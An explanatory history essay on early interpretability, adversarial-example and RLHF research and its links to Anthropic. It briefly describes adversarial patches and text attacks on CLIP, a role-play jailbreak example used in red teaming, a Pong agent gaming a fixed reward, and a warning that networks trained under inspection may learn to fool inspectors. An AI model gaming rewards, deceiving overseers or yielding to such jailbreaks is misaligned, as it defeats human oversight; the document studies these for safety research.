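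The formula treats the network as linear, meaning that effects add up. That is nearly true between neighbouring layers but less reliable between distant ones. The researchers acknowledged that recent studies had found many attribution methods unreliable, and they treated theirs as a placeholder for something better.

A layer can have tens of thousands of activations for a single image, too many to inspect. The team therefore used matrix factorization, a standard way of summarising a large table of numbers, to combine activations that tended to occur together into a few groups. These groups had to be recomputed for every image.

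According to the contribution statements at the end of the two articles, Mordvintsev, who isn't a founder of Anthropic, wrote the code that every experiment in *Feature Visualization* was based on and discovered the effect behind its main technical advance. Many of the ideas in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came from demonstrations he made in 2015. Olah generalised them from early 2017 and added attribution. Mordvintsev, Olah and Ludwig Schubert wrote most of Lucid, the software library that Google released with *Building Blocks* in 2018.

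### Distill

These contribution statements exist because the articles appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped found. It published articles with interactive diagrams and asked for unusually clear explanations. In a 2021 interview with Wiblin, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah says that science suffers from "research debt", the poor explanations and half-digested ideas that make a field harder to enter. Distill published an article co-written by Olah in 2016, though Wiblin dates the journal to 2018.

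Researchers could publish in Distill regardless of their employer. All five of the main articles from 2017 to 2021 appeared there: two from Google, two from OpenAI and one from both. Readers could follow them as a single series, and each article could use the methods of the previous one without reintroducing them.

The arrangement also meant that Olah published in a journal he had helped to set up. Ian Goodfellow handled the reviews of his articles in 2017, Justin Gilmer in 2018 and Phillip Isola in 2019. Having someone else handle them is a reasonable safeguard, although Goodfellow was Olah's colleague at Google Brain.

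### The activation atlas

The joint article, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), came out on March 6, 2019, when Olah and Schubert were at OpenAI and their three co-authors were still at Google. It aimed to give an overview of everything a layer could represent. Visualizing units one at a time doesn't give that, because units usually act in combination. The article compares that approach to learning English from the 26 letters without seeing any words.

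The researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded all of a layer's activations at one random spot in each. This gave a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each. A standard algorithm placed the lists on a flat map so that similar ones were close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell, and used feature visualization to turn each average into a small picture. On the map for a middle layer, animal heads shade into fur, then legs, then the ground and then water.

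They could also make an atlas of how the network told two labels apart. The atlas for grey whales and great white sharks showed something like a baseball on the shark side. The network seemed to use the same feature for a ball's red stitching and a shark's open mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". Adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan could change the label to "wok".

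To test how reliable such tricks were, they tried ten patches on 1,000 photographs each. The label changed to the intended one about 40% of the time. According to OpenAI's announcement, the noodles worked 45% of the time and the best patches up to 93%. Patches designed by computer work much more reliably, so the method isn't a strong attack. But people had predicted these mistakes by looking inside the network, which is better evidence that they understood it than an appealing picture would be.

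The atlas had serious limits. It showed only activations that occurred in the sample, it hid how features combined, and comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks wasn't useful. The researchers tested their patches on only one network.

Google contributed more of the work than readers might assume from the joint label. Shan Carter, at Google, wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments, and Ian Johnson, also at Google, inspired the original idea. Schubert did the numerical analysis of the patches. Olah contributed technically and wrote a substantial part of the text.

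### Reading circuits from the weights

Up to this point, the researchers had mostly asked what a unit responds to. A year later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, asked how the network computes that response. They looked at the weights, the connection strengths that training sets. All six authors gave OpenAI as their employer. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

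- Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular combination of units, though often it is just one unit.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

Their clearest example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each one responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The layer before it contains cruder curve detectors. To see how the network builds one from the other, take a unit that receives input from several earlier units, numbered k. Its activation at position (x, y) in the image is

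a(x, y) = ReLU( b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) · aₖ(x+i, y+j) )

ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, and b is a constant. The important part is wₖ, a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each earlier unit. Activity at a given spot raises the later unit's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

When the earlier unit is a crude detector for the same orientation as the later one, the 25 weights between them contain a band of strong positive values in the shape of the curve, surrounded by values that are slightly negative or close to zero. The total is therefore high when the crude detector is active all along the curve. When the crude detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve bending the other way suppresses the response. For a later unit with a different orientation, the whole pattern is rotated to match.

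The rule is to respond when there are short pieces of curve along this arc, all bending the same way. Training produced this rule without anyone programming it, and the researchers read it from the resulting numbers.

The researchers tested this explanation in several ways. Images generated for these units contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually became inactive while the next became active. In the most demanding test, they set all the weights by hand according to the supposed rule. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals, which would be unlikely if the explanation had missed something important.

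Some uncertainty remained because the 5 × 5 grids combine two steps of the network's calculation and leave out a ReLU between them. The researchers also couldn't explain many smaller weights.

A second example shows a problem for the method. In a later layer, one unit detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equivalent unit, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs. The researchers named this superposition. It probably saves units, because a layer can hold far more nearly independent directions than it has units, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. But it makes weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

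The evidence for the three claims is uneven. It is strong for curve detectors, although other researchers doubted that most units were so meaningful, or thought that networks relied mainly on texture. For the third claim, Olah and his co-authors offered only what they called anecdotal evidence, which was that two kinds of simple detector appeared in four well-known image networks. They also noted that others had suggested versions of the first and third claims before.

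Scale was a further problem. In another 2021 interview with Wiblin, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The largest language models had hundreds of billions, millions of times more. He hoped researchers could cover much of that difference by finding recurring patterns in the weights.

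### Multimodal neurons

The last paper in the series, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021), applied the same tools to CLIP, a very different network. Alec Radford had developed CLIP at OpenAI, and it learned to match pictures with their captions. The paper reported that some of CLIP's units responded to a subject in whatever form it appeared.

Neuroscientists had found something similar in people. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single cells in patients' brains, and one cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page from the university group Bau Lab, describes this study as the inspiration for the CLIP paper.

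Goh and colleagues examined units near CLIP's output by generating images that strongly activated each unit and by finding the images in a large dataset that activated it most. Their best-known example is a unit that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". For comparison, they chose an InceptionV1 unit that detects people, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

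According to OpenAI's summary, most of the units the researchers examined were easy to interpret. Some responded to emotions, parts of the world, art styles or famous people. But the method missed other knowledge. CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, yet the researchers found no unit or obvious combination of units that represented the city.

The findings also showed how text could fool CLIP. One unit responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", so writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make CLIP label it a piggy bank. Handwritten notes often worked too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper. Other units held offensive associations. One linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, much like the Google photo software failure that Amodei had talked about in 2016.

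Anthropic listed "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" among its team's earlier research, but only some of the people who wrote it were on Anthropic's team. Gabriel Goh led the project, discovered multimodal neurons and did much of the engineering. He and four co-authors still gave OpenAI as their employer when the paper appeared. Olah, who had left OpenAI about three months before publication, helped frame the article, mentored the others and wrote the section on units that respond to regions of the world.

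### What was new at OpenAI, and who moved

The main new method at OpenAI was reading algorithms from the weights and testing them by rebuilding the circuit, which none of the Google articles do. The Google team had already found and named units with several unrelated meanings, but explaining them by superposition was also new at OpenAI.

But the credit isn't quite as clear as the publication dates suggest. According to the contribution statement in *Zoom In*, Olah began trying in 2018 to explain units through their weights. He was at Google in March 2018 and at OpenAI by March 2019, so he may have started at either place. The work became a method at OpenAI. Goh found the first recurring pattern in the weights, and Nick Cammarata then extended the work to larger circuits and characterised the curve detectors in detail.

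OpenAI's team inherited a good deal from Google, including feature visualization, the Lucid library, and InceptionV1, the Google-trained network whose circuits it studied. Olah and colleagues wrote that all of their work on InceptionV1 was indebted to Mordvintsev.

Several collaborators moved too, though not all at once:

| Researcher | Google articles, 2015 to 2018 | Activation atlas, March 2019 | *Zoom In*, March 2020 | Multimodal neurons, March 2021 |
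| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chris Olah | All three | OpenAI | OpenAI | Had left for Anthropic |
| Ludwig Schubert | 2017 and 2018 | OpenAI | OpenAI | No employer given |
| Shan Carter | 2018 | Google | OpenAI | Observable, a software company |
| Ian Johnson | 2018 | Google | Not an author | Not an author |
| Alexander Mordvintsev | All three | Not an author | Not an author | Not an author |
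| Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata, Michael Petrov | None | Not authors | OpenAI | OpenAI |

*Zoom In* had six authors. Three had worked on the Google articles, and the other three joined the research at OpenAI. Mordvintsev, who had started the research, did not follow Olah to OpenAI. Olah was the only person in the table among Anthropic's seven founders, so the case for continuity between Google Brain and Anthropic rests largely on him.

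### When interpretability became safety research

It would be natural to assume that this was pure curiosity at Google and became safety research at OpenAI. The articles don't support that.

The earliest interpretability papers say little about safety. In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted to check what networks had learned, improve the networks' design and perhaps give artists a new tool. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* started from a growing sense that people needed to interpret neural networks, but it didn't argue that interpretability would make AI safer.

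The argument appears in March 2018, while Olah was still at Google Brain. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ends with the hope that interpretability will allow "meaningful human oversight" and help people build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". Because many goals are too subtle to write down as a formula, it describes learning from human feedback as a promising way to train systems. It warns, however, that people can correct only the behaviour they notice, and that a system may do the right thing in training for the wrong reasons. It therefore proposes letting people see how a network reached its decision, so that they can give feedback on the reasoning as well.

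The authors immediately pointed out a danger. Training a network to look good under inspection may teach it to fool the inspector.

That passage, written at Google Brain in 2018, joins two of the three aims that Anthropic announced in 2021, interpretability and human feedback. It is the best evidence in this line of research that part of the agenda took shape at Google Brain. But Olah and his co-authors were writing down an idea that people at several organisations were discussing. They thanked six people for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety, among them Dario Amodei and Christiano, who were at OpenAI, and Brown, who was probably at Google Brain. The human feedback method they cited came from OpenAI and DeepMind.

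Google's public post on it, by Olah and Satyanarayan the same day, discusses how networks do what they do and doesn't mention safety. The contrast is sharper with the activation atlas, which both companies announced on March 6, 2019. In a post by Olah and Schubert, OpenAI described it as "safety-relevant research" and said that poor understanding of networks made it harder to ensure they were safe in high-stakes uses. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), Google's announcement, presented the same results as a way to make machine learning more accessible and interpretable, with no mention of safety. The difference could be due to who wrote the posts, but since Olah had left safety out of his Google post a year earlier, the companies' habits probably played some part.

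Safety wasn't the standard justification for interpretability research at OpenAI either. *Zoom In*, the founding text of circuits research, justifies the work as science. Olah and colleagues compared their work to the first microscopes and asked other researchers to study neural networks as biologists study organisms. They valued circuits because claims about them are specific enough to be proved wrong.

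Olah made the fullest case for safety in 2021, after he had joined Anthropic. In his first interview with Wiblin, he described several levels of success. At best, people would understand a powerful system completely and could be confident that it wasn't lying to or manipulating them. Failing that, they might understand one part of it, such as its social reasoning. At the least, they would catch some problems before it was too late to start again, and learn how common such problems were.

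Wiblin suggested that Olah had spent eight years on the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Olah replied that he had often been wrong about safety and was not very confident in his views on it. In the second interview he said that he cared about understanding networks "for safety reasons", and also because he found it so strange that nobody understood them. Olah's account fits the articles better than Wiblin's does. The articles first expressed curiosity, added the safety argument in 2018, and continued to include both after Olah changed employers.

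### What Anthropic still uses

Anthropic's later work kept more of the ideas than of the tools. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They still described the model in terms of features and circuits, identified features partly from the examples that activated them most, and tested their explanations by changing features and checking the output. For example, when they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model named Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital. Generated images, the central tool of the Google years, had no real role because a language model takes in words, which can't be adjusted gradually like pixels. Because superposition makes most units in a language model too hard to interpret, the researchers trained a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model and traced the circuits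 through that, rather than reading the original weights unit by unit. They estimated that this gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

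## Adversarial examples research at Google Brain

Anthropic's 2021 list leaves out the research on adversarial examples that Tom Brown did at Google Brain. Catherine Olsson, an early Anthropic researcher but not one of its seven founders, worked on it with him in 2018. If the founders had simply brought Google Brain's safety research with them, this work should appear on the list.

### What an adversarial example is

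The term usually means an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model err. An attacker alters the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the classifier gives it a different label. As in feature visualization, the attacker adjusts the image and leaves the network alone. Let x be the original photograph, ŷ the wrong label that the attacker wants, and P(ŷ | x′) the probability that the network gives that label to an altered image x′. The attacker looks for

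x̂ = arg max over x′ of log P(ŷ | x′), where no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε

and a small ε keeps the change hard to see.

Distributional shift involves no attacker, so engineers mainly need to know how often the system will fail on the new data. An attacker can study the finished model and search for the rare input that breaks it, so good average performance offers little protection.

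Some researchers drop the requirement that the change to an input be small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted a definition from Ian Goodfellow that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They traced the focus on small changes partly to a 2013 paper by Goodfellow, Sutskever, Zaremba and others. Sutskever and Zaremba later worked at OpenAI.

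Google Brain put considerable effort into research on adversarial examples. In 2017 it ran a contest for attacks and defences at a major machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest.

### The adversarial patch

In *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), the researchers asked what an attacker could do without having to hide the change. They designed a sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen label wherever it appears in a scene. To make one, they pasted a patch p onto many training images x, each time at a random location l and with a random change t in size and rotation. Writing A(p, x, l, t) for the resulting image, they looked for

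p̂ = arg max over p of E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where E is the average over images, locations and changes. Averaging over images matters most, because it stops the patch from depending on any particular background. The attacker can therefore design it without knowing what else will be in the picture.

In their best-known demonstration, a classifier labeled an image of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a sticker printed with an adversarial patch on the table, it labeled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also trained patches against four classifiers and tested them on a fifth, where the patches still worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. A patch had to be fairly large to work reliably, though. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app that they hadn't trained against, but only when it filled a significant part of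 the view.

Brown and colleagues suspected that the attack works because a classifier must choose one label even when a photograph contains several objects, so it learns to pick whatever stands out most. They concluded that defending only against small changes was not enough. Others had already fooled classifiers with specially made glasses and with stickers on stop signs, but *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits Brown's team with introducing the patch attack.

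All five authors gave google.com addresses. One was Dandelion Mané, whom *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists as Dan Mané. In July 2017, Wiblin had listed Brown among the DeepMind and OpenAI researchers who wrote the human preferences paper, so Brown's google.com address supports the view that he moved from OpenAI to Google later that year.

### Birds and bicycles

Nine months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini et al., 2018) proposed a contest with almost no limits on the attacker. Five of its six authors, including Brown, Olsson and Goodfellow, were at Google Brain, and the sixth, Paul Christiano, was at OpenAI.

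"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" (2018) called for models that never make confident mistakes, at least on tasks where the right answer is clear. It argued that such models would protect against "unintentional accidents" as well as attacks, which connects it to the concern in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) about systems that are wrong but confident.

The contest had a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles:

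- A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or nothing. It may decline to answer on any attack, but it has to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly, so it can't win by staying silent.
- An attacker gets the model and its code, and may submit any picture at all, including new photographs and computer-generated images.
- Human judges look at the picture. If they all agree that it clearly shows a bird and the model says "bicycle", or the reverse, the attacker wins.
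- The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money.

In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) invited people to start with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. One of Google's baseline models scored 100% on ordinary pictures but only 1.6% and 4% under two of the attacks. All warm-up scores exclude the 20% of pictures on which the model was least confident. According to the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a model in December 2019 that scored 100% on everything, and the organisers were checking that entry and preparing the full contest. The page records no launch, so the full contest apparently never opened.

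Success in the warm-up was weak evidence of robustness, because the organisers had shown that adding random noise to the picture and rounding the model's output stopped two of the three attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. The project produced a well-designed test but didn't answer the question it was meant to settle.

### Doubts within the field

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Google Brain itself. Gilmer had co-written the patch paper, and Goodfellow co-wrote both the critique and the contest proposal. Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty recent papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They couldn't find a compelling real case in which an attacker would need to make an unnoticeable change. Spammers, for example, write their messages from scratch. People who illegally stream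 boxing matches crop the video, and their viewers don't mind. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning can make self-driving cars miss a stop sign by knocking it over.

Progress was also poor by the field's own standards. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later tests found weaker than reported.

Olsson shared some of these doubts. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she called small changes to images a valuable "toy problem" and thought it very unlikely that anyone would defeat a real system by altering every pixel a little. She expected the field would need a more realistic model of the attacker. But she thought networks' failures on such images showed that they weren't learning the concepts people hoped, and that researchers would have to fix this before relying on anything similar in a powerful system.

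So the critics objected only to a narrow version of the research, and the bird-or-bicycle contest was an attempt at a better one. Nicholas Carlini, who also helped create the contest, made a similar distinction in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that nobody is really going to attack a system by making it mistake a cat for guacamole, but that the mistake points to a basic weakness in machine learning models.

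### What Brown and Olsson did at Anthropic

Neither Brown nor Olsson continued the research on adversarial examples in Anthropic's early papers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), Anthropic's researchers tried to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. Brown worked with McCandlish and led the engineering for training large models and generating text from them, much as he had led the engineering of GPT-3. Olsson contributed ideas about alignment and advised on finding and training contractors. She and Kaplan also wrote a prompt of 14 invented conversations that showed the model how an assistant should behave.

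That prompt contained no examples of an assistant resisting manipulation or refusing a dangerous request. The paper mentions red teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures, as another possible use of its chat interface. Testing the model against determined attackers would come later, once the basic method worked.

### Why it did not become a founding theme

The change from images to text is the most obvious explanation for the absence of adversarial examples from Anthropic's 2021 list, but it can't be sufficient. Interpretability had to make the same change, and both interpretability items on the list involved networks that process images. The explanation does have some support. An attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but can't do that to a word. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's first large study of attacks on its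 models, also notes that computer-generated adversarial examples often look arbitrary and unintelligible to people, and treats them as a different kind of attack from the ones it studies.

The effect of Goodfellow's absence is harder to assess. He led the team that Olsson joined at Google Brain, but he neither helped found Anthropic nor co-wrote the two Anthropic papers discussed here. Adversarial examples research plausibly lost its strongest advocate, but none of the founders cites this as a reason in the accounts discussed here. Interpretability didn't need a whole team to move either, since Olah was the only founder who had worked on it at Google. The clearer difference is that Olah kept working on interpretability at OpenAI, while Brown turned to building large language models.

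Brown's own colleagues doubted the relevance of adversarial examples research, and their doubts are well documented. But there is no evidence that these doubts influenced Anthropic's choices, and they applied least to the kind of research Brown had been doing, which already allowed large and obvious changes.

OpenAI's priorities are probably a better explanation. In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, divided the safety problem into giving a system the right objective and making sure it pursues that objective reliably. He put adversarial examples in the second part. He said the team was interested in both parts but had so far concentrated more on the first, mainly through human feedback. Ziegler had been there for only about four months, but he was describing the team's work at the time. Olsson called it "Dario's team". A company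 founded by that team's leader was more likely to have human feedback as a founding theme than robustness to attack.

The subject also fitted awkwardly into the 2016 paper, which had set deliberate attacks aside.

Robustness still mattered to Anthropic's plans. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most plans for aligning a powerful model rely on helper models to train or check it, and that an exploitable helper undermines the plan. Askell and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, writing that such methods may depend on how robust the preference models are.

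### Red teaming as a possible descendant

The research may instead have continued under the name "adversarial training". In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), Dario Amodei included adversarial training among Anthropic's directions, alongside reward modelling, interpretability and efforts to characterise what models do. He wanted methods whose mistakes were unrelated. If two independent methods each catch 90% of a model's failures, only 1% get past both.

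Amodei gave the example of a user who asks for help robbing a bank. If the model refuses, the user can pretend to be a video game character and ask again. He proposed that one group train the model to behave well while another tried everything to make it misbehave, "until the models can't be broken by normal humans". Daniela Amodei added that the attackers should be varied. Anthropic's scientists tended to ask the model how to take over the world, while contractors asked how to poison a neighbour's dog.

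Ganguli and colleagues put part of this into practice by recruiting 324 people to talk to an assistant and make it behave badly. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the attacker chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to help train a preference model to score harmlessness, then used that model to make safer assistants. The 38,961 attacks covered three model sizes and four types of assistant.

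Assistants trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types of model showed no clear trend with size. At every size, the hardest model to attack was one that generated 16 replies and used a preference model to select the least harmful, but it often avoided harm by being evasive.

Anthropic's red teaming resembled the bird-or-bicycle contest. Attackers could type whatever they liked, and people judged whether an attack had worked. Both projects also had to deal with models that stay safe by not answering. To address this, the contest required correct answers on ordinary pictures, and Anthropic trained its preference models to reward helpfulness as well.

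There is much less evidence of direct descent. Ganguli and colleagues said their approach was closest to earlier studies in which paid workers provoked chatbots into offensive replies. They also said it was heavily inspired by work on testing language classifiers. They cited neither of Brown's Google papers on adversarial examples. Ganguli and Liane Lovitt led the project. Brown helped lead the training of the underlying models, and the paper credits Olsson only with taking part in conversations that shaped its ideas.

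The paper cites Brown's research on human preferences, which supplied the method of learning from pairs of replies. It also cites a study on extracting training data from large language models, which Brown, Carlini and others first released in December 2020, while Brown was still at OpenAI. That study is the closest thing to a personal link between the two periods, but Anthropic's researchers cited it as evidence that models leak private information, not as a source for their method.

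## Learning from human preferences

Before he went to Google Brain, Brown had worked on another kind of safety research that Anthropic used from the start. In June 2017 he, Amodei, Christiano and three DeepMind researchers published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes a way to train a system when nobody can write down its reward. They asked people to compare short video clips of the system's behaviour and trained it on the choices. Researchers now call this technique RLHF, and it is the "learning from human preferences" on Anthropic's list.

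Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of a program's behaviour, then trained a separate network to predict their judgments about the rest. This helps with tasks like getting a robot to scramble an egg, where success is hard to express as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A person can't easily demonstrate the task if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. Scoring everything the robot does is also impractical, because a program that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of experience.

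### How the training works

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program takes two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better one, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared.
3. Training adjusts the reward model, the network that predicts reward, to fit all the choices so far.

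As the reward model improves, the agent's behaviour changes, and the person sees new clips. Early clips show nearly random movement, while later ones differ in subtler ways.

To save the person's time, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the choices. The program then showed the person the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. The method was crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

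### From choices to a reward

The reward model gives a number for each step in a clip. Let R₁ be the total for clip 1 and R₂ the total for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose each clip has three steps. The model assigns rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 to the steps of clip 1, for a total of 2, and rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the steps of clip 2, for a total of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%.

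The model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the clip the person then chooses. The error is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. In the second case, training makes a larger adjustment, lowering the rewards in clip 1 and raising those in clip 2.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. The formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

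People also make mistakes. If the totals were 10 and 0, the formula would give the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, and a single careless click would produce an error of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the worse clip at least a 5% chance and keeps the error from any one click below about 3.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons also trained the reward model much better than scores did. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

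### Simulated robots and Atari games

The researchers first used tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent. They also removed less obvious clues about the goal. For example, a robot simulator normally ends an attempt when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn something from that even without a score.

Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

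On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the real score. On the task with a walking robot called Ant, people's choices worked better than error-free choices that a computer derived from the score. People had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The real score included a similar bonus, but people's choices apparently guided the agent better.

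The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained with a similar algorithm on the real score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between games could be due to chance.

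In the best-known result, which had no score to compare it with, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers gave the feedback for these tricks themselves, so only the other experiments show that untrained people can teach an agent.

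The method was also cheap. The researchers estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and the labour for 5,000 comparisons about $36 at the US minimum wage. Reducing the number of comparisons much further would have saved little.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had listed a reward function fixed in advance as a possible defence against reward hacking, but warned that it might create other weaknesses, and the Pong agent's behaviour is an example of one.

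### What existed before 2017

The idea of learning a reward from people's preferences predated Christiano and colleagues, who wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work that Riad Akrour and others had published in 2012 and 2014. The earlier work used much simpler tasks and described them to the program through hand-designed features. It also asked people to compare whole attempts, which takes more time per comparison than the short clips that Christiano and colleagues used.

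Christiano and colleagues took their method of asking for feedback largely from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others, who had tested it only on simulated choices. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained agents on real people's ratings since 2009, also on simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues said their main contribution was making the approach work with deep reinforcement learning, on much more complex behaviour.

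Christiano had also been thinking about using human judgment in place of a written goal. His essay *Approval-directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action and takes the one he expects Hugh to rate highest. The 2017 system also relies on predicting what a person would think, but its agent looks for behaviour with the highest total reward over time, so it still pursues a goal, although a learned one. The 2017 method is closer to Christiano's essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which the 2016 paper drew on.

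### Did it carry out an agenda set at Google Brain?

The 2017 paper arguably carried out part of the agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the earlier paper's section on scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with a simple balancing task, then moving to Atari games, where the agent could ask for feedback at the most useful moments, and then to something harder, such as robot locomotion, with a person supplying the rewards. The 2017 experiments included pole balancing, Atari games and walking robots, and they used human feedback and a program that chose what to ask about.

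Amodei made the connection himself within weeks of publication. He told Wiblin in July 2017 that he and others had done follow-up work "to implement the research agenda described in the paper", and he placed the new method on the "reward hacking, scalable supervision side" of that agenda. This is better evidence than the founders' later recollections because he said it at the time, before Anthropic existed.

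The agenda is harder to trace to Google Brain. Google Brain researchers led the 2016 paper, but its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning came mainly from Christiano, who was at Berkeley. In the setup it describes, the agent also sees numerical rewards on some of its attempts, rather than people's choices between clips. Microsoft's biography of Amodei lists work on putting people into the training loop under OpenAI and describes his work at Google only as language processing and safety.

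The authors' affiliations support the same conclusion, though they are easy to misread. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind but gave google.com addresses, which may be one reason people credit "Google" with the method. Brown gave no employer in the first version. In the conference version that December, he appears under Google Brain, with the footnote "Work done while at OpenAI". The footnote also shows that Brown worked at OpenAI before Google Brain, an order his undated profile left uncertain.

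The 2017 paper put into practice part of an agenda that Google Brain had led and published. That part came from Christiano, and OpenAI and DeepMind did the work. Christiano probably deserves the most individual credit, since he was the first author and had written the earlier essays. Half the authors were from DeepMind, whose researchers later built a wider plan around learned rewards in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

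Amodei's reason for the research had little to do with any employer. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, he divides intelligence into making predictions, taking actions, and having complex goals. He thought that researchers had neglected goals, and that it could be dangerous if the other two got too far ahead. He told Wiblin that some colleagues at OpenAI thought the 2017 paper was ordinary machine learning and didn't see what it had to do with very advanced AI.

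### The move to language models

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method from tasks that people can easily judge from a video, such as a robot's backflip, to language, which people use to express most complicated wishes. It applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. All eight authors, including Christiano, Amodei and Brown, gave OpenAI as their employer.

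The language model wrote four continuations of a text, and a person picked the best. The reward model used the formula from 2017, with four options instead of two and a single reward for each whole text. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards higher rewards, using PPO, an algorithm that Schulman and others at OpenAI had published in 2017.

A language model trained only to please a reward model soon stops writing normal English. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

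R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )
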